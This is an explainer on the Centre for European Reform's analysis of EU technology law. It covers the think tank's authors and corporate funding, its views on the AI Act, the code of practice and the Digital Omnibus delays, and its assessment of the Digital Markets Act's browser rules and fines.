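# The Centre for European Reform on EU regulation of AI and technology

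## What is the Centre for European Reform, and who writes its work on technology?

The Centre for European Reform (CER) is a small think tank that studies the European Union and proposes ways to improve it. Charles Grant, a former journalist at *The Economist*, directs it, and its researchers work in London, Brussels and Berlin. They write mostly about defence, trade, energy and Britain's relations with the EU. Since 2021, the CER has also published regularly on how the EU should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and large digital platforms, and on how much Europe should worry about relying on foreign technology. Zach Meyers, a competition lawyer, wrote most of this work on technology.

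According to its *Mission statement*, the CER wants an "open, outward-looking, influential and prosperous" EU with close ties to its neighbours and allies. It describes itself as pro-European but not uncritical. It thinks European integration has done more good than harm, but that the EU under-performs in many respects. It is not affiliated with any government, party or EU institution.

The CER dates its founding to 1998, when it opened its first office and Grant left *The Economist* to work there full time. Wikipedia gives 1996, which is probably when the idea was conceived, since *Europe's future* (2026), the CER's annual report for 2025, mentions both the 1998 office and the "30 years since the CER's conception". The CER opened a Brussels office in January 2017 and a Berlin office in October 2018, after Britain had voted to leave the EU.

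Twelve people worked at the CER in 2025. They published 52 papers, held 53 events and posted 21 podcasts. The CER took in £1,402,390 in 2024, slightly less than the year before, and spent about £18,000 more than it took in. For comparison, openDemocracy's *Who Funds You?* (2023), an audit of British think tanks, lists incomes of £5.4 million for the Institute for Government and £20 million for Chatham House, the foreign-affairs institute.

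Most CER papers are either "insights", which are short comments on a current question, or "policy briefs", which are longer and work through a case in detail. In 2025 the CER published 36 insights, 15 policy briefs and a conference report. Much of its technology work is published as insights, including Meyers's 2024 papers on Britain's AI plans and on putting the EU's AI law into practice. An insight should not be expected to provide as much evidence as a full study.

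Besides publishing papers, the CER briefs ministers, officials and European commissioners in private. Most of its events are off the record and by invitation. In February 2025, for instance, it held a dinner in Brussels on digital competition with Benoît Cœuré, the head of France's competition authority. The CER acknowledges in its annual report for 2025 that a think tank's impact is never easy to measure.

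### The authors

Meyers studied law at the University of Melbourne and then spent more than ten years as a competition and regulatory lawyer in Australia, the United States and Britain. He also advised developing-country governments, regulators and the World Bank on competition reform, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Zach Meyers*, an author profile from his CER years. He specialised in network industries such as telecoms, energy, payments and airports, where one firm often owns something its rivals cannot do without and a regulator sets the terms for using it. EU law on digital platforms borrows a good deal from this kind of regulation.

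He joined the CER in 2021 as a research fellow, and the CER introduced him in a podcast called *The EU's plans for Big Tech*. He became a senior research fellow and then, in 2024, assistant director. In January 2025 he left for Brussels to become director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a separate research body with its own members. The CER still publishes him and lists him as a non-resident associate fellow. What he writes for CERRE is his own work and not the CER's.

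European Sources Online, a catalogue of writing about the EU, has 46 entries under Meyers's name up to the end of 2024. One is *How Europe Can Make the Most of AI*, a CER paper from September 2023 that he wrote with John Springford. Springford, also an associate fellow of the CER, works mainly on trade, migration and the economics of Britain's relationship with the EU.

The CER's publication lists show its dependence on Meyers for this subject. The annual report for 2024, *Can Keir Starmer reset relations with the EU?* (2025), lists six papers with a digital or technological subject in the title. Meyers wrote five of them alone and the sixth with Sander Tordoir, the CER's chief economist. The list for 2025 has three such papers. Meyers wrote two, one from the month he left and one from July. Hannes Berggren, who does not appear on the CER's staff list, wrote the third, a September insight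 on reforming the EU's digital rules.

Late that year, Meyers also co-wrote two broader policy briefs, on the single market and on economic security, with CER colleagues including the trade specialist Aslak Berg. In July 2026 the CER published a paper on the European Commission's plans for "tech sovereignty", which it lists under Meyers's name. None of the researchers who stayed after he left has technology as a stated specialism. The CER's view of technology regulation has therefore largely been that of Meyers, a lawyer whose main job has been elsewhere since January 2025.

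### The funding

Most of the CER's money comes from companies. They join as corporate members and in return receive invitations to roundtables with policy-makers, access to the CER's researchers and "exclusive analysis", according to its *Support us* page. Some also pay towards particular projects and events.

The CER's corporate members include large American technology firms. In the 2023 AI paper, the CER named Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft as members, beside a disclaimer that the views in it were the authors' alone. The donor list for 2025, in the annual report of February 2026, has the same five, with Facebook listed under its parent company's name, Meta. All five are in the higher of two membership bands, "30-50K", which has fourteen names, including Airbus, Shell and JP Morgan. The lower band includes Vodafone, Visa, the online retailer Shein and two anonymous donors.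 Meta was missing from the list for 2024, and an undated list on the CER's *Corporate members* page has Google in the lower band.

The CER publishes contributions in bands, not exact sums. In 2024 Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were each in the 30-50K band. If the figures are in pounds, like the CER's accounts, the four together paid between £120,000 and £200,000, or roughly 9 to 14 per cent of that year's income. Apple and Google gave further, undisclosed amounts for projects and events. No single firm gives enough to determine whether the CER survives, but losing all four at once would hurt it, because it already spends slightly more than it earns.

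The CER has rules to stop donors from influencing its conclusions. Under its *Integrity statement*, researchers must never lobby for a donor's interests, and the director and senior colleagues decide what to publish. The CER does not give its researchers "lines to take". Sponsors of an event may have a say in its format, content and participants, but the CER makes the final decision. These rules address pressure on researchers during their work, but companies may still choose to support think tanks whose outlook already suits them, so that those think tanks grow while others struggle.

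Campaigners against corporate lobbying make roughly that complaint about Brussels as a whole. In *The Lobby Network* (2021), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl described a leaked Google memo with a plan to "reset the political narrative" on new EU rules. They argued that such narratives gain force through repetition, including by think tanks that take the industry's money. Their leading example was a Google-funded report by another think tank, the European Centre for International Political Economy, which estimated that a law the Commission had not yet proposed would cost nearly €85 billion of GDP. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, makes the same charge more strongly, saying that the industry pays for an "echo chamber".

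Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl name several think tanks in their chapter on these narratives, but not the CER. They do name Philip Lowe, a former head of the Commission's competition department, as a partner in Oxera, a consultancy that had written for Amazon about the EU's platform law. Lowe is also a distinguished fellow of the CER and sits on its advisory board. The two groups do not comment on that connection, and Lowe's CER papers in 2024 were about electricity markets and carbon offsets.

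The closest thing to outside criticism of the CER on this point is *Think Tanks & NGOs and Big Tech Firms*, an undated list from AALEP, an association of EU lobbyists. The list follows a complaint that such ties make corporate influence harder to scrutinise, and it links the CER to Microsoft, Apple, Qualcomm and Vodafone. It also links CERRE, where Meyers now works, to eight technology and telecoms companies. A list of donors is not evidence of what they got in return, and no critic appears to have tried to show, paper by paper, that technology money shaped what the CER wrote.

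The CER's funding from other industries has drawn more pointed attention. McClenaghan (2012), in *Big banks and think-tanks*, for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that 11 per cent of the CER's £1.2 million turnover came from financial firms, similar to technology companies' share today. She noted that the CER had argued against a tax on financial transactions and for looser regulation of the eurozone, but judged it "more open than most about its sponsors". TobaccoTactics' *Centre for European Reform*, an entry on a site that tracks the tobacco industry, records that British American Tobacco gave the CER £10,000 in 2000 and that the CER belonged to a network of free-market think tanks until 2009.

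openDemocracy did not include the CER among the 64 organisations it graded for funding transparency in 2023, but under its public criteria the CER would probably get a C, the middle of five grades. An A requires a think tank to disclose the exact sum from every large funder. A think tank that uses broad bands can still get a B if it names all its funders, but the CER had two anonymous donors in 2025, which seems to rule out a B unless each gave less than £5,000.

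According to Wikipedia, the CER's positions "tend to be anti-regulatory". The footnote cites the CER's mission statement, which does not discuss regulation, so the label is only the judgement of whoever wrote the sentence, though it may still be right. The CER's latest annual report contains evidence for and against the label. Grant complains there that the Commission imposed "too many onerous regulations" on business before 2024, but the report later includes a warning against rushing to deregulate without studying the effects.

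### The laws in question

The CER's technology papers repeatedly discuss four EU laws. The newest is the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. "High-risk" systems are those used in areas that the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and those in regulated products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems carry no such duties. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which among other things postpones the high-risk duties.

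Sorting by use works badly for models that can do many things, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act therefore has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which Meyers and Springford called "foundation models" in 2023. Providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the rules are somewhat lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

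The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 is about competition and applies to "gatekeepers", firms whose platforms are so large and entrenched that other businesses can hardly avoid them. Ordinary competition law requires the Commission to investigate a firm's conduct and show that it harms competition. The DMA instead sets fixed rules in advance. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services above a rival's in search results. Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are all gatekeepers. They are also the CER's five big American technology members, so each has a direct stake in what the CER writes about this law.

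The Digital Services Act (DSA), also from 2022, deals with what appears on platforms. Online services must give users a way to report illegal content and explain why they remove posts. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, including Shein's, must also assess and reduce wider risks, such as those to elections or children. The Trump administration regards the law as illegitimate, according to the CER, and has barred its chief architect, the former commissioner Thierry Breton, from the United States.

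The oldest of the four is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. Anyone who handles personal data needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, and people may ask to see, correct or delete what an organisation holds on them. The regulation matters for AI because the text and images developers collect for training often contain personal data.

The GDPR is also the standard example of the "Brussels effect", a term the law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012. A firm that wants European customers must follow EU rules in Europe. If running a separate version for everyone else would cost more than it saves, the firm will follow those rules worldwide, and the EU ends up setting standards for people who never voted for them. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its customers everywhere. The effect is weaker when products are easy to split by region.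 When the DMA obliged Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone in 2024, Apple allowed them in the EU but not in the United States.

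## What does the CER want from EU rules on AI?

The CER wants European businesses to start using AI quickly, under rules that bind everyone but give companies a large say in how to comply. It set out most of this position in two papers, one published in September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and the other in December 2024, four months after the Act entered into force. The EU has since postponed the Act's most demanding rules, partly because of a delay that Meyers had predicted.

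### Getting businesses to use AI

In *How Europe can make the most of AI*, Meyers and Springford (2023) argued that Europe's biggest economic risk from AI was failing to use it. European productivity growth had been slow for 15 years, and service companies, which matter most to the economy, lagged well behind American ones. In 2021 only 8 per cent of EU enterprises used AI in any form. Citing a 2019 book by the economist Thomas Philippon, they added that European companies tend to adopt new technology 10 to 15 years after American ones.

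Meyers and Springford were not very worried that most large models came from America. They pointed out that the United States did very well in the late nineteenth century by using European inventions in its own industry. Britain today is good at basic research, but its productivity has stalled because its businesses do not invest in existing technology. Even useful inventions can take decades to bring economic benefits. The first personal computer went on sale in 1971, but computing did not visibly raise American productivity growth until 1995. AI might spread faster, since a firm does not usually need new buildings or cables to use it. Meyers and Springford wanted governments to help with research grants, tax incentives, training and visas for skilled workers.

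The figures the CER cites show that Europe is slow to adopt new technology, but not that regulation is the cause. *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Meyers, 2025) cites Eurostat data from January 2025 in which 13.48 per cent of European firms said they used AI. Use has risen since 2021, and the lag of 10 to 15 years describes earlier technologies. In a later paper written for IE University in Spain, not the CER, *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI* (2025), Meyers cited a finding that American-owned companies in Britain used information technology better than British ones did when Britain was in the EU. Because both had to follow the same rules, he thought management, company culture and access to capital probably mattered more than regulation.

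The CER thought Europe should have an AI law despite the need for speed. Meyers and Springford thought AI could do damage without breaking any existing law, and that this would put businesses off using it. Large developers had promised to behave responsibly, but customers have to take voluntary promises on trust, so these promises help companies that already have a good reputation and do little for unknown start-ups. Binding rules would put the two on a more equal footing. Meyers and Springford conceded that some small firms would find compliance hard, so they wanted few requirements for low-risk uses such as drafting documents and keeping records. The argument that binding rules would help start-ups is plausible, but it holds only if start-ups gain more from customers' trust than they spend on compliance, and the two offered no figures for either.

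Meyers and Springford also set the question of safety aside. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had just spoken of a "risk of extinction from AI". They called this alarmism unwarranted for something that was "currently no more than an advanced form of autocomplete". That description is now out of date, because AI agents in late 2026 can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their reason for dismissing the risk therefore no longer holds, although greater ability does not by itself make extinction likely.

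In fairness, they wrote "currently", and they said that their paper dealt only with the economy. But their main advice still depends on a view about safety, which is that only wide adoption would show whether AI posed risks that called for more regulation. This is sensible for gradual harms that a government can correct, but much less so for sudden or permanent ones. By November 2025 Meyers himself thought that AI agents, which can enter into contracts and steer their users' choices, would probably need more regulation.

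### Three objections to the draft AI Act

Meyers and Springford called the Commission's draft a "reasonable basis" for dealing with riskier uses of AI, but they had three main objections.

The first was that the draft added new duties without explaining how existing law applied to AI. A company thinking of using a model might want to know who owns the model's output, who is liable if that output is defamatory, and whether a developer that broke data protection law must retrain the model. They wanted the EU and its member-states to review their laws and answer such questions. They also wanted broader "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms can test products on real users under supervision. The draft's sandboxes helped firms comply only with the AI Act and data protection law.

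The final Act left most of these questions open. The Commission planned a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it. Meyers called this unfortunate, although he thought the directive might have made the law even more complex. Sandboxes are also slow to arrive, as member-states have until August 2027 to get at least one running, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

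The second objection was that the draft defined AI too broadly. It covered software that could "generate outputs" using techniques such as statistical methods, which might include the long-established algorithms behind Google's search engine. The final definition is somewhat narrower. It requires an AI system to operate with some autonomy and to "infer" from its input how to produce its output, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It probably still covers a search engine that learns from data, but this matters less than Meyers and Springford feared, because the law imposes few or no duties for most AI systems.

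But they were right to worry about small duties that apply to everyone. The 2024 Act required all providers and deployers of AI systems to make sure their staff understood AI. The Commission later proposed dropping this requirement and estimated that doing so would save businesses €222.75 million a year, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). That was more than half of the maximum saving from the whole proposal.

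The third objection concerned companies that build on or use other people's models. Meyers and Springford wrote that the draft placed most responsibility on the "deployer" of an AI system and not on the developer. Their wording was loose, because the draft placed most duties on the "provider", the company that sells the finished system under its own name. But such a company may have built its product on someone else's model, without access to the code or the training data, and could hardly be expected to correct faults in either. Meyers and Springford also warned against the opposite mistake of imposing heavy duties on every model, even one used only for harmless tasks.

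Under the final Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must pass information about them to the companies that build on them. Companies that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and having a person oversee it. This answers much of the objection, but by 2025 Meyers had a new one. In the Intereconomics article cited above, which he wrote at CERRE and not for the CER, he argued that the rules are written as if there were a simple chain from model to product to user. In practice, developers often train models on the output of other models, so a provider may be unable to vouch for everything that went into its own model. He suggested that regulators should accept a provider's best effort.

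### Flexible duties and many enforcers

Meyers (2024) returned to the subject for the CER in *Implementing the AI Act*, after the text was settled, and examined how the law would work. He began with the "bewildering combination of authorities" in charge. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. Each member-state also has one or more authorities to oversee the testing of AI systems before sale, and others to police systems already on the market. One country might give the job to its data protection agency and another to a product safety regulator, and the two could interpret the same duty differently. Within a country, regulators might fight over a product that spans several industries. Meyers wanted member-states either to put one authority in charge, as Spain planned to do, or to find a quick way of settling differences.

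Events have partly proved him right. Niestadt lists delays in naming national authorities among the problems that led the Commission to revise the Act. The Commission then proposed to give the AI Office more of the work, including oversight of AI systems whose maker also supplies the underlying model. Meyers has since gone further in the paper for IE University, calling for a single European enforcer for the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

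Meyers also complained that the Commission can change the law's scope. It can add uses to the high-risk list and alter the test for which models pose systemic risk, so a company might design a product that counts as low-risk and later find it tightly supervised. He asked the Commission to publish guidelines on how it meant to use these powers. Guidelines would help investors, but the powers exist for a good reason. Law-makers had to add rules for general-purpose AI models midway through their negotiations because ChatGPT appeared, and a law that only they could update would soon fall behind again. Meyers acknowledged this problem a year later, when he called for "adaptive" regulation that could update automatically.

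Meyers was much more positive about how the Act words its duties. Providers of the most powerful models must "mitigate" systemic risks, not eliminate them. Providers of high-risk systems need to deal only with risks that they can reasonably reduce, down to a level "judged to be acceptable", and their systems must be "appropriately" accurate and secure. He preferred duties defined by outcomes to fixed instructions, which might be impossible to follow or go out of date. The standard for what is appropriate can also rise as technology improves, without a new law.

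Under the Act, Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are mainly responsible for turning the word "appropriate" into practical steps that companies can follow. Companies take part in these bodies, and if the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Meyers saw two advantages in this co-regulation. Companies get certainty, which they would lose if they proposed a standard too weak for the Commission to accept. Regulators get the knowledge of people who understand AI better than they do. He added that 81 per cent of CENELEC's standards are identical to global ones, so European standards could have influence abroad. However, CENELEC deals with electrical technology, so this figure is a poor guide to agreement on AI standards.

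The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had objected to this arrangement in 2021, when the Commission published its draft. They argued that the standards bodies, private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. Consumer groups and other outsiders have limited influence there, and the European Parliament cannot veto the standards. Their objection is strongest where a standard involves a choice about values. Engineers may know best how to protect a system from hackers, but they have no special expertise in deciding how much discrimination by a recruitment tool is acceptable. In response to doubts about the process, Meyers proposed opening the standards bodies to all firms, including foreign ones, but did not mention consumer groups or trade unions.

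### The code of practice

Meyers also predicted that the standards would be late, calling the Commission's target of April 2025 unrealistic. The rules for general-purpose AI models were to apply from August 2025, so the Act provided for a temporary code of practice that model providers could follow to show they complied.

The AI Office first planned to draft the code in private, mostly with the providers. After much criticism, it invited nearly a thousand participants. Meyers thought the Office was sensible to abandon the first plan, but that the second went to the other extreme. The drafters had nine months from the Act's entry into force and were led by academics rather than technical experts. He feared they would include untested ideas, or use the code to add duties that law-makers had not agreed on. But he praised the early draft for linking each part to a provision of the Act.

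Meyers was harsher in the Intereconomics article a few months later, calling the code a "cautionary tale" about abandoning genuine co-regulation. He wrote that providers and national regulators were supposed to do most of the drafting, but the Commission had given civil society groups and others a significant say. This fits poorly with his earlier view that the AI Office was right to drop a process dominated by providers. The Act is also less clear on this point than he suggests. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw up the code, and civil society, academics and independent experts may support the process.

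The final code appeared in July 2025, more than two months late. It has three chapters. The first gives providers a standard form for documenting their models. The second covers copyright and, for instance, commits providers not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data. The third applies only to the most powerful models. Their providers must assess dangers such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over the AI, and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept.

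Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral all signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Meyers had expected this complaint from industry, but by then he did not share it. In a CER insight published that month, *In transatlantic trade talks, the EU must keep digital policy off the table* (2025), he wrote that the code "walks back some onerous rules" in earlier drafts. He thought the Commission had mainly wanted to spare European AI firms paperwork. The crowded drafting process had produced a code that most of the leading Western developers would accept, and his worst fears about it had not come true.

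### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The standards for high-risk systems were even later than Meyers expected. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then another in August. The first harmonised standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, came out only in October 2026, and the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the rest were still in development. The Commission had not asked for standards for general-purpose AI models, so the "temporary" code remains in use, although it does not give companies the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

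This delay exposed a weakness in the approach Meyers had praised. Flexible duties suit companies if a standard tells them what to do, but without one they have to guess what a regulator will accept. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Commission wanted the duties to start once standards or other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament preferred fixed dates and adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a deal in early May 2026, and the law took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. It changed the timetable as follows.

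| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in sensitive areas, such as recruitment or credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The omnibus also amended the Act to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

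The case for the delay is that companies should not have to meet requirements that nobody has yet spelled out. Most business groups supported it, and associations of small firms stressed that they needed standards and official guidance first. The Commission estimated that its proposals would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, of which the new timetable accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. In the paper for IE University, published the same month as the proposal, Meyers wanted policy-makers to consider fully what proposed laws might do.

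Campaigners, trade unions and consumer groups disagreed that the changes were technical. Niestadt describes a public letter calling on the EU to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay. People refused a job or a loan by an AI system will not have the Act's main safeguards until December 2027.

Another dispute was about transparency. Under the 2024 Act, a company that makes an AI system for a sensitive area can decide that the system is not high-risk because its task is narrow, but must still register it in an EU database. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement. Campaigners and the EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep it. They had a good argument, since without a register outsiders would struggle to find out which companies had exempted themselves.

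Some critics doubted that the reform would achieve its economic aim. Bruegel, another think tank, argued in *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) that weakening users' rights was unlikely to help Europe catch up with American technology markets. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thought the EU had done too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thought the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were too demanding and the omnibus mostly delayed them.

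Meyers had made a similar point in Intereconomics before the Commission published its proposal. He wrote that cutting reporting requirements would help, but that the real burden probably lay in the Act's substantive demands, which did not seem to be up for debate. He did not want to scrap the law, however, and warned in the paper for IE University that radical changes would disadvantage companies that had already invested in meeting the EU's rules. A long postponement does some of the same harm, because a company that prepared for August 2026 has spent money that its slower rivals could put off spending.

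The CER itself has published little on the AI Act since then. None of the titles it lists under Meyers's name between December 2024 and July 2026 mentions the Act. The closest is *A reform agenda for the single market*, by Berg, Cornago and colleagues, which in October 2025 proposed, among many other things, that the EU use self-regulation and co-regulation more often, especially to reconcile data protection law with AI. By then the standards bodies had missed both of their deadlines under the AI Act.

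## How does the CER think Europe should deal with large American technology firms?

The CER wants the EU to make the largest American platforms open up to competitors without discouraging Europeans from using American technology. It backed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in 2022 but asked for a narrower and more flexible law, and in 2023 it saw little economic harm in relying on American AI models. By July 2026 it considered that reliance a security problem, though it still doubted that Europe should try to copy American services.

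### Core platforms and ancillary services

Shortly before law-makers settled the text of the DMA, *No pain, no gain?* (Meyers, 2022) examined two complaints from the companies the law would regulate: that it would reduce innovation and that it would make their services worse. The critics included Amazon, Apple and Facebook, all CER members. Meyers thought both complaints had some merit, but still expected the law to do more good than harm.

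In Meyers's view, the effect on innovation depended on which services the law covered. A gatekeeper's core platforms are the services that made it powerful, such as Google's search engine or Amazon's marketplace. Businesses and customers draw each other to the same platforms, so one or two tend to win most of the market and keep it. Meyers was not convinced by the large technology firms' argument that they had to innovate constantly to avoid depending on one another, because they rarely challenged each other's core platforms and usually failed when they did, as Microsoft did with its Bing search engine. Google was even paying Apple up to $15 billion a year to be the default search engine on iPhones.

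He therefore wanted firm rules for core platforms, and he supported the European Parliament's proposal to make social networks interoperable. Users could then leave Facebook for a competitor and still see their friends' Facebook posts, so Facebook would have to offer a better service to keep its users.

"Ancillary" services are those that a gatekeeper sells alongside its core platform, such as Apple Pay or Amazon's delivery service. Meyers thought strict rules for these services could do harm, because a new service may need many users before it works well, and the gatekeeper may only be able to find them by promoting it on its core platform. He argued that Google would never have developed Android, its free operating system for phones, if the law had stopped it from using Android to steer people towards its other services. He wanted the DMA to intervene only where a gatekeeper shut out competitors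 entirely or seriously restricted consumers' choice, and thought ordinary competition law could deal with the rest.

The Android example also shows a problem with this distinction, because Android helped Google protect its search business on phones and is now a core platform itself. Regulators may act too late if they leave new services alone until those services exclude competitors. Competition law is also slow. The Commission investigated Google's promotion of its own shopping service for more than six years before fining it in 2017.

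### Why services had to get "worse"

Meyers accepted that the DMA would make some services less convenient. Apple and Google would have to let people install apps from outside their own stores, which might expose some users to unsafe software. Companies would need consent to combine personal data from different services, so users would see more pop-up requests. App developers could insist on a payment method that was more awkward than Apple Pay.

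Meyers called this inconvenience an intended effect of the law. People stay with one company's services partly because they work together so smoothly, and may never look for an alternative if nothing interrupts them. Users can also pay for convenience without realising it. Apple Pay and Google Pay, for example, charged high fees, which developers passed on in their prices. Meyers expected most of the inconvenience to fade as competitors improved their products. He admitted that accepting it in the meantime was a large departure from competition law, which generally tries to avoid even short-term harm to consumers.

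But he also worried that people would come to hate the DMA as much as they hate cookie requests. The draft had one exception, which let a gatekeeper take its own security measures before allowing unapproved apps. Meyers thought it was too narrow, because there could be good reasons to relax other rules too. For instance, a company might need to combine data from several services to detect fraud. He also thought it was too easy to abuse, since a gatekeeper could design its security measures to obstruct competitors. He wanted the Commission to be able to exempt a company from any rule that would seriously harm consumers, but to approve each exemption individually.

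Law-makers preferred rules that applied automatically because they feared lengthy appeals and large numbers of technical requests. The final DMA allows exemptions for public health and public security, and lets the Commission suspend a rule that threatens a gatekeeper's economic viability in the EU. It has no general exemption for cases where a rule harms consumers.

Meyers was right that the DMA could not work without active enforcement, and the European Commission has had to engage closely with gatekeepers. Its first assessment of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), describes "constant regulatory dialogue" as the main way of enforcing the law.

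### The iPhone browser example

The DMA's main duties took effect in March 2024. That week, Meyers (2024) warned in *What to expect from the Digital Markets Act* that giving people more choices would not always increase competition. His best example was the web browser on the iPhone.

Apple had made its own browser, Safari, the default, and the DMA required it to let users choose from a list of browsers. Meyers expected many people to pick the name they knew best, Google's Chrome. Chrome was already the most popular browser in Europe, so a rule meant to loosen Apple's hold on its customers might strengthen Google instead. The Commission had avoided this problem with Microsoft by leaving its Edge browser and Bing search engine unregulated, as both were small challengers to Google. It could not do the same for Safari, because the DMA applies mainly on the basis of a service's size and importance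 to businesses, not whether it challenges a larger rival.

Smaller browsers were growing at Safari's expense, according to Six Colors' *DMA's browser choice requirement benefiting third-party browsers*, a summary of early figures that Reuters collected from six companies. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, also names Ecosia, DuckDuckGo, Qwant and Aloha among the browsers and search engines that gained.

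From 15 months after the rule took effect, Europeans used Firefox, a browser from the non-profit Mozilla, about 113 per cent more on iPhones than they would have without the rule, judging by trends in countries outside the EU. On Android phones the increase was only about 12 per cent. Apple showed the list to all existing users, while Android phones showed it mainly to people with new devices. A rule's effect can therefore depend heavily on how companies carry it out.

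Firefox started from a very small share of iPhone users, so doubling its use does not threaten Safari or Chrome. Chrome may have gained on iPhones as well. Still, Meyers underestimated how many people would choose a lesser-known browser.

The list of browsers has not changed the technology the browsers use. Apple long required every iPhone browser to use Apple's engine, the software that turns a page's code into what the user sees. In *The Digital Markets Act is delivering real wins*, Open Web Advocacy, a group that campaigns for more open browsers, welcomes the gains for smaller browsers but says there is still no competition between engines.

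### Fines and the 2026 review

Meyers also predicted in 2024 that companies would dispute the details for years. Apple had announced new fees and security measures for developers who wanted to sell apps outside its store. He thought that many of the security measures were reasonable but that Apple might be tempted to hinder rivals. The DMA gave the Commission no quick way to decide what fee would be fair, so he expected many developers to stay with Apple's store in the meantime.

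The Commission has since fined three gatekeepers.

| Date | Company | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | Stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta | Making users accept the combining of their data for advertising or pay for a subscription | €200 million |
| July 2026 | Google | Favouring its own services in search results | €460 million |
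| July 2026 | Google | Restricting app developers from directing users to offers outside its app store | €430 million |

The decision on Google's search results concerns services such as shopping, hotels and transport, which Meyers had mostly wanted to leave to competition law. The Commission reached it 28 months after opening the investigation, far faster than in the earlier shopping case, but the fine was much smaller than the €2.42 billion in that case. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, calculated that it came to 0.13 per cent of the annual turnover of Google's parent company. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent.

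The order for Google to change its practices may matter more than the fine. The European Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, after which it could face further penalties (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google had already started testing new ways of showing shopping, hotel and flight results, which the Commission called "substantial progress".

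In its April 2026 review, the Commission concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. More than 40 companies had built products using people's right to move their data, and new app stores had opened on the iPhone. Users of some other messaging services could now write to people on WhatsApp. Like Meyers, the Commission thought any inconvenience would probably be temporary and was sometimes necessary.

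However, the Commission was judging its own law, and it gave more examples of new options than measurements of prices or market shares. It was still considering how to assess the DMA's impact in a structured way.

The Commission also decided not to make social networks interoperable, the reform Meyers had expected to put the most pressure on large firms in the long run. The DMA requires interoperability only of messaging services. A study for the Commission found that social networks would be harder to connect than messaging services, and that few users or businesses were asking for it. The technical difficulty is a better reason to wait than low demand, which is not a strong argument because people seldom ask for something they have never been able to try.

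Apple called for the DMA's repeal in September 2025, arguing that the law delays new features for Europeans and makes their devices less secure. Meyers had taken the security risk seriously, but he had also warned that gatekeepers might comply in ways that users dislike to turn the public against the law. Apple has an interest in blaming the law rather than its own way of complying.

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks the law is too weak. It praised the Commission's enforcement but said the review had missed a chance to tackle cloud computing, AI and social media. Other respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted tougher enforcement and complained that gatekeepers were sidestepping their duties.

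Meyers noted in 2024 that the Commission had not regulated any cloud service, even though the DMA allowed it to. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services.

### Competition between AI models

In their 2023 paper on AI, Meyers and Springford thought the market for foundation models might not become as concentrated as the search market. There were already dozens of models, many of them at least partly open for others to use and adapt. They accepted that training a model was expensive and that American cloud companies controlled much of the computing power, but thought newcomers might overcome these barriers.

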